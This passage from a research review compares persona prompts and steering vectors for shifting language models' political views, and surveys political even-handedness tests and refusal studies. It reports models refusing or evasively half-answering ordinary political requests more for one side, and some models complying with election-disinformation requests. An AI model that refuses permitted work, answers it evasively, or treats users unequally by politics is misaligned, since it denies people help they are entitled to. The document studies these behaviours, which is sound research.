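Gemma's average null rate was 0.00 percent in all four combinations. Llama's was 7.3 percent with CAA alone and 8.1 percent with CAA plus arguments. With Steering Target Atoms, it was 10.5 percent alone and 5.5 percent with arguments. These rates are averaged over the multipliers, so the rates at the strongest settings may be much higher.

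Kabir and colleagues applied an SAE to the chat version of Llama that its developers had trained on the base model. This mismatch could have weakened Steering Target Atoms in Llama, so it is useful that CAA, which doesn't use an SAE, gave the same pattern and also produced null replies.

The null replies are harder to interpret. The paper describes them as refusals but doesn't break them down by type, and a multiplier of −5 is strong enough that some could be broken text.

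The team also measured whether the steered models gave the same answer when the arguments changed, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With CAA or Steering Target Atoms at −1, no topic scored above about 0.3 in either model. With the conservative persona, Gemma scored much higher on tax policy and military spending, but not on several other topics.

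Kappa is misleading when nearly all answers are the same, so this may not mean that a model holds a position more firmly under a persona than under a vector. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two sets of arguments. It gives the liberal answer both times on 90 of them and changes sides on the other 10, five in each direction. Its answers match 90 percent of the time, but its kappa is −0.05, because two sets of answers that are each 95 percent liberal would match 90.5 percent of the time by chance. Llama at −1 was still mostly liberal, so its low scores may be a poor measure of how firmly it held its positions.

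### How fair the comparison is

The experiment compares the two models more reliably than it compares prompts with vectors. Both models answered the same questions under the same personas, so the difference between Llama and Gemma is fairly secure, at least for this question set. But the vectors had an advantage because the team built them from 874 questions of the same kind as the test questions, while each persona was a few general sentences with no example answers. A fairer test would include worked examples in the persona prompts.

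The strengths aren't matched either, because no one knows what multiplier the conservative persona corresponds to. One solution is to raise the multiplier until the steered replies are as coherent as the prompted ones, and then compare the methods. This doesn't work with an A-or-B test, because a single letter has no coherence to measure.

Kabir and colleagues tested both personas but studied liberal steering much less. After the layer sweep, they used it only at a multiplier of 1, to estimate ideological positions. They explain that they concentrated on the conservative direction because answers varied more there. They could have learned little from liberal steering with these questions anyway, because both models already gave liberal answers about 95 percent of the time. The results therefore show that Gemma can move further right than Llama, but not whether either model resists conservative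 steering more than equally strong liberal steering. Testing that would require questions on which the models' default answers are conservative or evenly divided.

The sample is also only two small models, both released in mid-2024. They differ in developer, training data, size and number of layers, any of which could explain why one was easier to steer. Larger models tend to follow political personas better, so they may respond differently to vectors too.

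### Benchmarks on the same models

Other studies compare prompts and vectors more broadly, though not for politics, and several use the same models as Kabir and colleagues. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept. The team tried the vectors at 14 strengths and chose the best strength for each concept on a separate set of instructions.

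A judge model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the steering score 0, as happens when a model only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge".

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text, scored by AUC. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the same model and layer that Kabir and colleagues steered:

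| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.940 | 1.075 |
| Difference of averages | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.108 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.631 | 0.191 |

The difference of averages detects concepts slightly better than a prompted model does, but steers less than a third as well. The probe detects almost as well as the others but barely steers. A probe that separates conservative from liberal text could likewise be poor at steering a model's politics. The improved SAE steering in *Steering LLMs?* came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but LoRA scored only 0.602 in this setting.

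Many AxBench concepts are close to single words or phrases, so they are much narrower than a political outlook. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters, using a benchmark that sets each target at three levels of detail. For a personality that values autonomy, the broad target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrow one is to use the word "self-authored". The models tested included Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

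The table gives their results for personality, again as a harmonic mean of three scores but on a scale from 0 to 4. "Examples" means the prompt included three sample questions, each with a matching and a non-matching answer.

| Method | Gemma: broad | Gemma: middle | Gemma: narrow | Llama: broad | Llama: middle | Llama: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
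| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 | 2.46 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Prompt with examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 2.58 | 2.99 | 0.08 |

The simple vector did about as well as a plain prompt on broad targets in both models, but it failed completely on narrow ones. A general conservative outlook resembles a broad target, so vectors should have a reasonable chance of steering political views, and AxBench probably understates how well they would work there. A specific position, such as support for a flat tax, would be harder to produce with a general conservatism vector.

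Vectors can clearly move Llama-3.1-8B, since a difference of averages raised its broad personality score from 0.52 to 2.58. Each score covers only eight concepts, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's weak response to political steering must therefore have a narrower cause, such as the political subject matter, the particular vector or the A-or-B format.

### Longer texts, and both methods together

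In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared prompts and CAA vectors on longer texts. They asked 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families to summarise conversations, news and scientific articles, and used the vectors or prompts to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries.

The smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, wrote news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 by default, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27, and a vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Vectors generally had more effect than prompts in small models and about the same effect in larger ones. The prompts hardly affected the quality of the text. Vectors with strengths above 2 damaged it in every model, though less in larger ones. The models first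 invented facts that suited the requested tone and then repeated words.

Toxicity was the exception, as the vector had almost no effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama until it reached a strength of 2, at which point text quality was falling badly. Braun and colleagues think this is because developers train the models to avoid toxic language. Llama's response to conservative steering looks similar, with little change at low strengths and more failed replies at high ones. But this is only weak evidence of a similar cause, because a poor vector could produce the same pattern.

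Combining a prompt with a vector worked best at moderate strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as a vector alone at 1.5. A persona with a weak vector would probably work better than a strong vector alone for getting a conservative voice from an open model, though sentiment in a news summary is a much simpler target than a political outlook.

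### Why a prompt acts differently from a vector

A prompt also changes a model's activations, so researchers can compare its effect with that of a vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a reply that a model wrote under a steering prompt and run it through the model twice, with and without the steering instructions. The difference in activations is the prompt's effect on each token of the reply. They find that a prompt changes the activations at some tokens strongly and at others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts them by the same amount at every token.

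Their alternative keeps one direction but calculates a separate strength for each token:

```
h' = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z
```

z is the steering vector, α is the overall multiplier, and w and b are learned parameters that set how strongly each token is steered. If h·w + b is 2 for one token and −0.5 for the next, then with α = 1 the first receives 2z and the second nothing. The team trained z, w and b to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations at one layer or at all layers.

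The test used Llama-3.1-8B and three personality traits, including sycophancy. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The scores below are for replies as coherent as the prompted ones, which solves the problem of matching strengths.

| Method | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, equal push | 30.2 | – |
| Trained on the prompt's effect, equal push | 50.1 | 91.3 |
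| Trained on the prompt's effect, separate push for each token | 74.7 | 96.4 |

The prompt itself scored 95.7. A separate push for each token makes a large difference at one layer. Across all layers, an equal push for every token does nearly as well, so much of the improvement comes from training the vectors on the prompt's effect and adding them throughout the model. Scores also depend on the coherence level at which the methods are matched. The plain difference of averages scores 49.8 instead of 30.2 if the replies' coherence may fall to 80 out of 100.

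Kabir and colleagues used two simple methods at a single layer, and these results suggest a better vector might have moved Llama further. But Heyman and Vandeputte train only on prompted replies that succeed, so if Llama refuses to play a conservative on LGBTQ+ rights, there are no successful replies on that topic to train on.

The all-layer version also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B. But AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal. Any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt also did more damage elsewhere. In Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.30 on the two-point scale, with an average normalised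 drop of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on instructions in four languages other than English. The steering usually still worked, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent. Vectors trained on examples had better trade-offs than vectors computed as simple differences of averages. A good prompt is still the safer choice for anyone who only wants a model to speak in a certain way.

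### What each method can show

For someone studying a model, the choice between prompts and vectors is less clear, because they test different things. A persona prompt shows what happens when a user asks the model for a political voice. The result depends on whether the model can interpret the request, has enough information to play the role, and declines because of its training. Steering with a vector involves no such request, and shows whether one direction in the activations, measured on particular examples, is enough to change the answer.

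Vectors can rule out some explanations that depend on wording. Llama gave null replies even when the team steered it with a vector and no persona. If many of those were real refusals, the persona's opening line can't fully explain the null replies. Researchers can also adjust a vector's strength in small steps to see whether a model changes its answer before its text breaks down or only afterwards.

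Prompts are better than vectors at showing that a model can give a certain kind of answer. A single conservative answer under a persona proves that the model can produce it, but a vector that fails to bring out that answer may just be a bad vector. Llama did give conservative answers in the conservative role, most often on gun control and social welfare, so its small response to CAA can't mean that it is unable to produce any. It may still be unable to produce them on other topics, such as abortion and climate, where its answers stayed mostly liberal.

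The most informative test would combine a persona prompt with a steering vector. If Llama refuses a question in the conservative role, but gives a coherent conservative answer when a weak conservative vector is added, the model was evidently already capable of giving that answer. Kabir and colleagues combined their vectors with arguments but not with personas, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

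## Whether conservative and liberal requests get equal compliance

A model can respond equally strongly to conservative and liberal requests and still seem to favour one side, because its default answers already sit near one end of the scale. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer 95 percent of the time by default, roughly as Kabir's two models did. One way to define pushes of equal strength is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its opposite. Here is a push of 2 in each direction:

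```
log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

default             ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94    95% liberal
liberal push        2.94 + 2 = 4.94           99.3% liberal
conservative push   2.94 − 2 = 0.94           72% liberal
```

The liberal push raises the liberal share by 4 percentage points and the conservative push lowers it by 23, so the change in points alone makes the model look far more compliant with conservative requests. It can even hide real resistance to those requests. If the conservative request had only half the effect, a push of 1, the liberal share would fall from 95 to 87.5 percent, and that drop of 7.5 points would still be almost twice the change in the liberal direction.

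The final answers give the opposite impression. A user who asks for the liberal answer gets it 99 percent of the time, while one who asks for the conservative answer gets it only 28 percent. Both descriptions are correct. The final answers matter more to someone who wants a conservative voice, while the shift in log-odds better describes how the model responds to instructions. However, log-odds are only a convenient unit, and a prompt may not add the same amount from every starting point.

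*Framing the Narrative* reports that wording a survey question to favour its "pro" side moved nine models' answers by 0.74 points on average, while favouring the "anti" side moved them by 0.23. The experiment can't show whether the models are more easily swayed toward one side or whether the gap reflects where their answers started.

The default leaning from which researchers measure steering may not be fixed either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the questions and answer options the same and changed only the identity of the person asking, across 30,990 responses from six models. It argues that a measured leaning may partly reflect the model's adaptation to whoever seems to be asking. If so, the default already includes some of that adaptation.

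### How far a model moves and how close it gets

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measure both how far a model moves from its default and how far it remains from the requested position. In May 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, with 12 personas and one neutral system prompt. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in three strengths. Every model answered 70 questionnaire items ten times under each prompt, which produced 63,700 responses. The models had to choose one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the team converted the choices into positions on scales from 0 to 100.

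The choice of persona explained 88 percent of the variance in economic positions and 93 percent on the "society" scale, which runs from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained less than 3 percent on either scale. The personas' effect was not due to their length, since on DeepSeek a neutral persona as long as the strongest political ones moved the answers by about 4 points, while the political ones moved them by an average of 38.

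The personas were bound to account for most of the variance because the team wrote them to cover the political range, so these percentages don't mean that the choice of model hardly matters. In an earlier audit that Bućan and colleagues cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, the model explained more than 90 percent of the variance. The interaction, the share of variance that arises because models respond differently to the same persona, is more useful for judging equal compliance. It was about 8 percent for economics and 5 percent for society, several times the share due to differences in the models' average positions.

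The next table shows the results for the strongest version of each persona. The team measured movement on a plane that combines the economic and society scales, but measured the remaining distance along only one of those scales.

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
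| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Right-wing economic personas moved the models further, but the models ended up closer to the target with left-wing ones. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach a right-wing target. The log-odds example showed the same effect with percentages instead of distances.

Bućan and colleagues also attribute the social results to the starting point, but it accounts for less of the gap there. The authoritarian personas moved the models further than the libertarian ones did and also brought them closer to the target. The libertarian figure is hard to interpret because the team placed the libertarian target at the "progress" end of the society scale, though libertarians aren't necessarily progressive.

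The government scale, which runs from authority to liberty, gives a better comparison because it fits both personas. The models started near its centre, at about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered their score to about 6, which is 89 percent of the distance to the authority end. The libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, about 67 percent of the distance to the liberty end. The models had similar room to move in either direction, so their starting position can't explain much of this difference. However, the personas may not be equally extreme. The authoritarian one opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation", and the libertarian one would need to be just as uncompromising for a fair test.

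A more extreme persona didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left-wing persona than under the next milder one. The team suggests that training to limit extreme answers is a possible cause. The questionnaire could also be responsible, since a revolutionary might reject moderate reforms that it scores as left-wing.

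The models also matched some combinations of views more closely than others. In a smaller follow-up, the team asked for an economic and a social position together. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the two mixed ones. In another follow-up, a persona that was right-wing and authoritarian but didn't mention social traditions moved every model into the traditional half of the society scale. A request for a standard American liberal or conservative may therefore succeed more often than a request for someone who favours high taxes and traditional families. But the questionnaire's items may link these views, which would produce the same pattern.

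This audit provides little evidence about refusals because the models had to pick a label. In a short test that allowed refusals, DeepSeek refused 5 of 420 items, 1 of 140 with the authoritarian persona and 4 of 280 with the libertarian and left-wing personas. That is too few refusals to compare political directions, and the test didn't include the other six models.

Some of the movement may also come from models switching from neutral answers to definite ones. By default, the models chose "neutral" 38 percent of the time on average, ranging from 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82 percent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Under the radical left-wing persona, the average fell to 2 percent. The scale counts a change from neutral to left-wing as movement, even though the persona has not overcome an opposing view.

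### Unusable answers in five languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* steers Llama-3.1-8B with vectors and reports failed answers separately for each political direction. It adds a vector to the output of each of 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total. Each vector is the difference between the head's average outputs for liberal and conservative English texts, with 1,280 texts per side. The steering strength, α, works as it does in Kim and colleagues' formula.

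The model then answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in five languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each. The table gives the average number of unusable answers (refusals or irrelevant text) out of 62 at strengths of 20, 25 and 30.

| Language | No steering | Conservative: 20 / 25 / 30 | Liberal: 20 / 25 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 0.7 |
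| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0 | 19.8 / 32.8 / 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 19.5 / 25.6 / 37.1 | 2.2 / 4.5 / 34.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 1.1 / 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 / 17.5 / 10.5 | 5.2 / 14.5 / 10.3 |

These numbers must be counts, as the caption says, although the paper's text treats the numbers in a similar table as percentages. The smallest value before rounding is 0.09, which is one unusable answer averaged over 11 wordings. As a percentage, one unusable answer out of 682 (62 × 11) would be 0.15.

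In English, conservative steering produced no unusable answers, and liberal steering produced very few. In Turkish, liberal steering at a strength of 25 made 53 percent of the answers unusable, while conservative steering made almost none unusable. In Romanian, conservative steering made 31 and 41 percent of the answers unusable at the two lower strengths, compared with 4 and 7 percent for liberal steering. At a strength of 30, more than half were unusable in both directions.

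This is probably because vectors built from English texts disturb each language differently. A trained rule against voicing conservative views is a less likely explanation, since it would have to operate in Romanian but not in English, and a rule against liberal views would have to operate in Turkish. Turkish, Romanian and Slovenian aren't among the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, which may make them easier to disrupt, although Slovenian held up well until the highest strength. Counting refusals and irrelevant text separately would help show which explanation is right.

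The English results also differ from Kabir's, in which the same Llama model gave more null replies as conservative steering grew stronger. Kabir added a vector to the residual stream and asked A-or-B questions, whereas this team changed the outputs of attention heads and used a four-point scale, and the steering strengths aren't comparable. Still, the results show that steering Llama to the right in English doesn't always produce null replies.

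Unusable answers also weaken the evidence that steering worked. The study reports that the vectors shifted political positions in all five languages. In Turkish, however, the position measured after liberal steering at a strength of 25 is based on usable answers to only about 29 of the 62 statements. The model may have been hardest to shift on the rest.

### The same direction in different tasks

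Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to steer three small models on tasks other than writing essays. One experiment combined a steering vector with a persona, which Kabir's experiments did not. Zhang asked the models whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and supplied the first words of the answer: "The person would most likely vote for". As in Kim and colleagues' essays, this opening left little room for refusal.

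With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden, however strongly Zhang steered them to the right. The conservative persona gave less stable results. When steered to the right, Llama-3.1-8B chose Trump more often, as expected, but Llama-2-7B chose Biden more often and Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed.

Zhang sees the stability of the liberal persona as a sign of rigid alignment. A simpler explanation is that "Biden" is the obvious answer to a question about a liberal voter. If a model is 99.9 percent certain of an answer, lowering the log-odds by 2 still leaves it 99.3 percent certain. But "Trump" ought to be an equally obvious answer for a conservative, so the conservative persona's lower stability is some evidence of a real asymmetry.

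Another task was to label 240 political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. When Zhang steered Llama-2 to the left, it labelled more statements conservative, as though its neutral point had also moved left. Qwen mostly did the same, but Llama-3.1 usually labelled more statements liberal. Zhang concludes that the left–right direction may work differently in different models. Comparing "conservative steering" across models could therefore mean comparing different interventions.

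Zhang also had Llama-2 rewrite the statements in neutral language. For a statement about transgender rights and privacy in schools, steering to the left produced a fluent sentence with an added phrase about "systemic oppression and discrimination". Steering equally far to the right produced a vaguer version that then became incoherent. Zhang reports that leftward steering generally gives coherent progressive text, while rightward steering often makes the writing less fluent. A user who wanted a conservative rewrite would therefore get a worse result even if the model never refused.

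### Right-wing personas in harmful requests

Some of the earliest evidence of unequal refusals comes from requests that models should refuse. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models for material that could be used in a disinformation campaign in British elections. Many of the requests specified a left-wing or right-wing speaker.

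Most models complied, and only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Their refusals favoured the left in two ways. All three were much more likely to refuse when the supposed speaker was right-wing, and they were also more likely to refuse to write false stories about Labour politicians than about Conservative ones.

The models should have refused these requests for both sides, so their lower refusal rate for left-wing speakers shows a weaker safeguard. It doesn't show that they would refuse an honest request for a conservative argument. They may have learned from examples in their safety training to associate right-wing voices with disinformation or abuse, although Williams and colleagues did not test this. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some ordinary questions about elections, so part of their problem was probably too much caution about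 elections in general.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 3, released nine months after Llama 2, was not among the models that refused often. The measurement was also fairly rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the replies, and in a check of 100 replies, human labels confirmed 84 percent of those it had called refusals.

### Tests with paired requests

A test can avoid the problem of unequal starting points by comparing how well a model carries out two opposing requests instead of measuring how far its opinions move. Anthropic released an automated test of this kind in November 2025, and other researchers have since used it. According to its technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test combines 150 topics with 9 types of task that users might commonly ask for help with, which gives 1,350 pairs of requests. A pair might request one persuasive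 essay in favour of Democratic health policy and one in favour of Republican health policy. Other tasks include writing stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then looks for three things:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get helpful replies of similar depth, with equally strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
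- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence that begins "However".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

In Anthropic's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Llama 4 also refused the most, at 9 percent, while Grok 4 hardly refused. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions about political balance, which could have raised the Claude models' scores.

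Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness of the test, so Anthropic repeated part of it with other graders. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 92 percent of pairs. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed with one another on 85 percent.

But the remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* finds that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Such a reply might say only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. The judges differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as help.

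In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's test on newer models in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The last two rows show a small open model, Qwen3-14B, before and after the training method the paper introduces.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Replies with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
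| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98% | 0% | 43% |

Refusals explain only part of the unevenness. Grok 4.3 treated 47 of every 100 pairs unevenly. It refused 10 percent of requests, or about 20 of the 200 in every 100 pairs, so refusals can account for at most about 20 uneven pairs. In the other 27 or so, Grok answered both requests but answered one better. Gemini refused nearly as often, about 16 times per 100 pairs, but scored 91 percent, with only 9 uneven pairs, so it probably refused both requests in some pairs.

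Grok 4 scored 96 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent, but the drop doesn't establish that Grok became less even-handed between versions, because the scores come from different judges and the models may have run with different settings.

None of these columns shows which side the model favoured. The refusal rate pools both sides, and a pair counts as uneven whichever half got the worse reply. Here are three imaginary models, each tested on 100 pairs. The scores assume that every refusal is plain, every other reply is equally good, and a pair counts as even if the model declines both halves:

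| Model | Liberal requests refused | Conservative requests refused | Refusal rate | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines both halves of 10 pairs | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| B: declines one half of 20 pairs, split equally | 10 | 10 | 10% | 80% |
| C: declines the conservative half of 20 pairs | 0 | 20 | 10% | 80% |

Only model C is biased against conservatives, but its scores are identical to model B's. The test labels each request by side, so anyone who runs it could report refusals separately for each. Without that breakdown, a low overall refusal rate still limits the possible gap. GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent of all requests, so if every refusal had been on one side, it would have refused about 2 percent of that side's requests. For Grok 4.3 the limit is 20 percent.

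### OpenAI's test with five slants

OpenAI published an evaluation a month before Anthropic's. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one contains "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 to 1 for political bias.

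The model is supposed to stay objective whatever the user's slant, and the questions don't ask it to argue for one side, so the test measures resistance to pressure more than willingness to help. The slanted versions also differ in more than politics. In one set on young mothers, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the conservative ones ask about the media and brainwashing.

OpenAI found little bias in its models' replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in replies to charged ones. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones. Refusals were rare, and bias more often took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or emotional language. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3.

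The stronger pull of liberal questions could mean that the models go along with liberals more readily, but a left-leaning default could produce the same result. Suppose a model starts one point left of neutral, and charged questions move it three points in either direction. It ends up four points from neutral after the liberal question and two after the conservative one, so it looks more responsive to liberals when the score is distance from neutral. When the score is distance moved, a left-leaning default can instead make a model look more responsive to conservatives.

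### What consistency training changes

Phan and colleagues' training method rewards a model for treating the two sides alike. To measure unequal treatment, they first built another set of paired requests from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model gets requests to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five different wordings, for a total of 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 4 × 5).

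In one example, GPT-5.5 received separate requests to attack Christianity and to attack Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity covering abuse, colonialism and sexual shame. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of specific laws and movements. Each reply is defensible on its own, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

The choice of pairs matters a great deal, because some subjects deserve more criticism than their counterparts and an honest model would answer those pairs unevenly. The list also matches empathy with logic, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. Anthropic's pairs, which take opposing sides of the same policy topic, are easier to defend.

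Phan and colleagues use two scores. For "sentiment consistency", a judge compares both replies for differences in framing, such as more hedging or harsher words for one side. For "helpfulness consistency", the judge rates each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the team averages the ratings. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50 percent, the same as a model that partly helps both, so the second score doesn't measure consistency.

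Using two scores helps catch two opposite shortcuts: hedging about everything, which treats both sides alike but is little use to either, and enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants, which is helpful but may produce slanted text for both sides.

The team trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They used about 1,000 prompts, half for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward rises as replies become more direct and substantial. On the sentiment prompts, the judge compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic, and the balance score is highest midway between them. The reward is then

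```
reward = balance score × helpfulness score
```

Multiplying the scores keeps the reward low for a balanced but empty reply. If such a reply scores 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. Adding the scores would give it 1.1, more than the 1.0 for a reply that scores 0.5 on each.

Training raised Qwen's sentiment score from 21 to 62 percent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent, both higher than any frontier model the team tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies during training and GPT-5.5 did so afterwards, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one judge's preferences.

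The result on Anthropic's test is more convincing because the team didn't use that test for training and its requests are worded quite differently. Even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent, and refusals fell from 4 percent to zero. If the refusal figure is accurate to the nearest point, any remaining gap between refusals of conservative and liberal requests must be very small on this test. The model also mentioned opposing views slightly more often than before, so it didn't become more willing to help simply by dropping its caveats.

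Instructions alone achieved less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the sentiment score rose from 39 to 51 percent, but the helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent. Many replies that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. A user who asked for a one-sided argument would probably have received a more balanced text that gave them less of what they wanted.

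Training for equal treatment also changed Qwen's own political preferences. When the team asked it to choose between pairs of policies, its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where simulated versions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump score −9.6 and +9.7. It still leaned toward the Democrats, but less strongly. In separate questions about trading off lives, Qwen valued the lives of people with various political orientations differently from a moderate's life, typically by a factor of 28 before training and about 5 afterward.

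Phan and colleagues did not test personas. Their training rewards replies midway between left and right on some prompts and direct help on others. A persona prompt asks for direct help in being one-sided. The trained model argues for either side on request, so it might also play conservatives and liberals equally well. It might instead play both as moderates, and an even-handedness score would not reveal that, because the conservative and liberal replies in each pair would still match.

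## Which topics and which users draw refusals

Chat models also refuse political requests without a persona prompt. This matters for persona experiments because a model that already refuses questions about abortion may also refuse them when prompted to act as a conservative. The refusal rate depends on the topic, the information the model has about the user and, for Chinese politics, where the developer is based.

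### Repeating an encyclopedia

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) compared topics by asking chat models to repeat Wikipedia articles, a task that calls for no opinion. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which surveys public opinion, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for each topic and removed irrelevant pages by hand, which left 3,121 articles in 52 categories. Each prompt was "repeat after me:" followed by the text of an article, either in English or machine-translated into Chinese.

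Between July and September 2025, the team ran these prompts about every two weeks on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and, after its release in August, GPT-5. They also sent the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that applies labels such as violent, hateful or sexual to text. To find refusals, they searched the models' responses for listed phrases and error messages.

| System | Refused or flagged | Categories with the most refusals | Rate on Chinese sensitive topics |
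|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | US political figures; politics and government; Chinese sensitive topics | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Politics and government; religion in society; social impact of technology | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | Chinese sensitive topics; media and news; Covid-19 | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | Chinese sensitive topics; ideology and political systems; politics and government | 30.5% |
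| Moderation endpoint | 2.4% | Chinese sensitive topics; age and generations; criminal justice | 5.2% |

The 20 Chinese topics make up about 5 percent of the list but probably account for more than half of DeepSeek's refusals. Its refusal rates were similar in English and Chinese, but the articles it refused most often differed. In English they were on freedom of speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese they were on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

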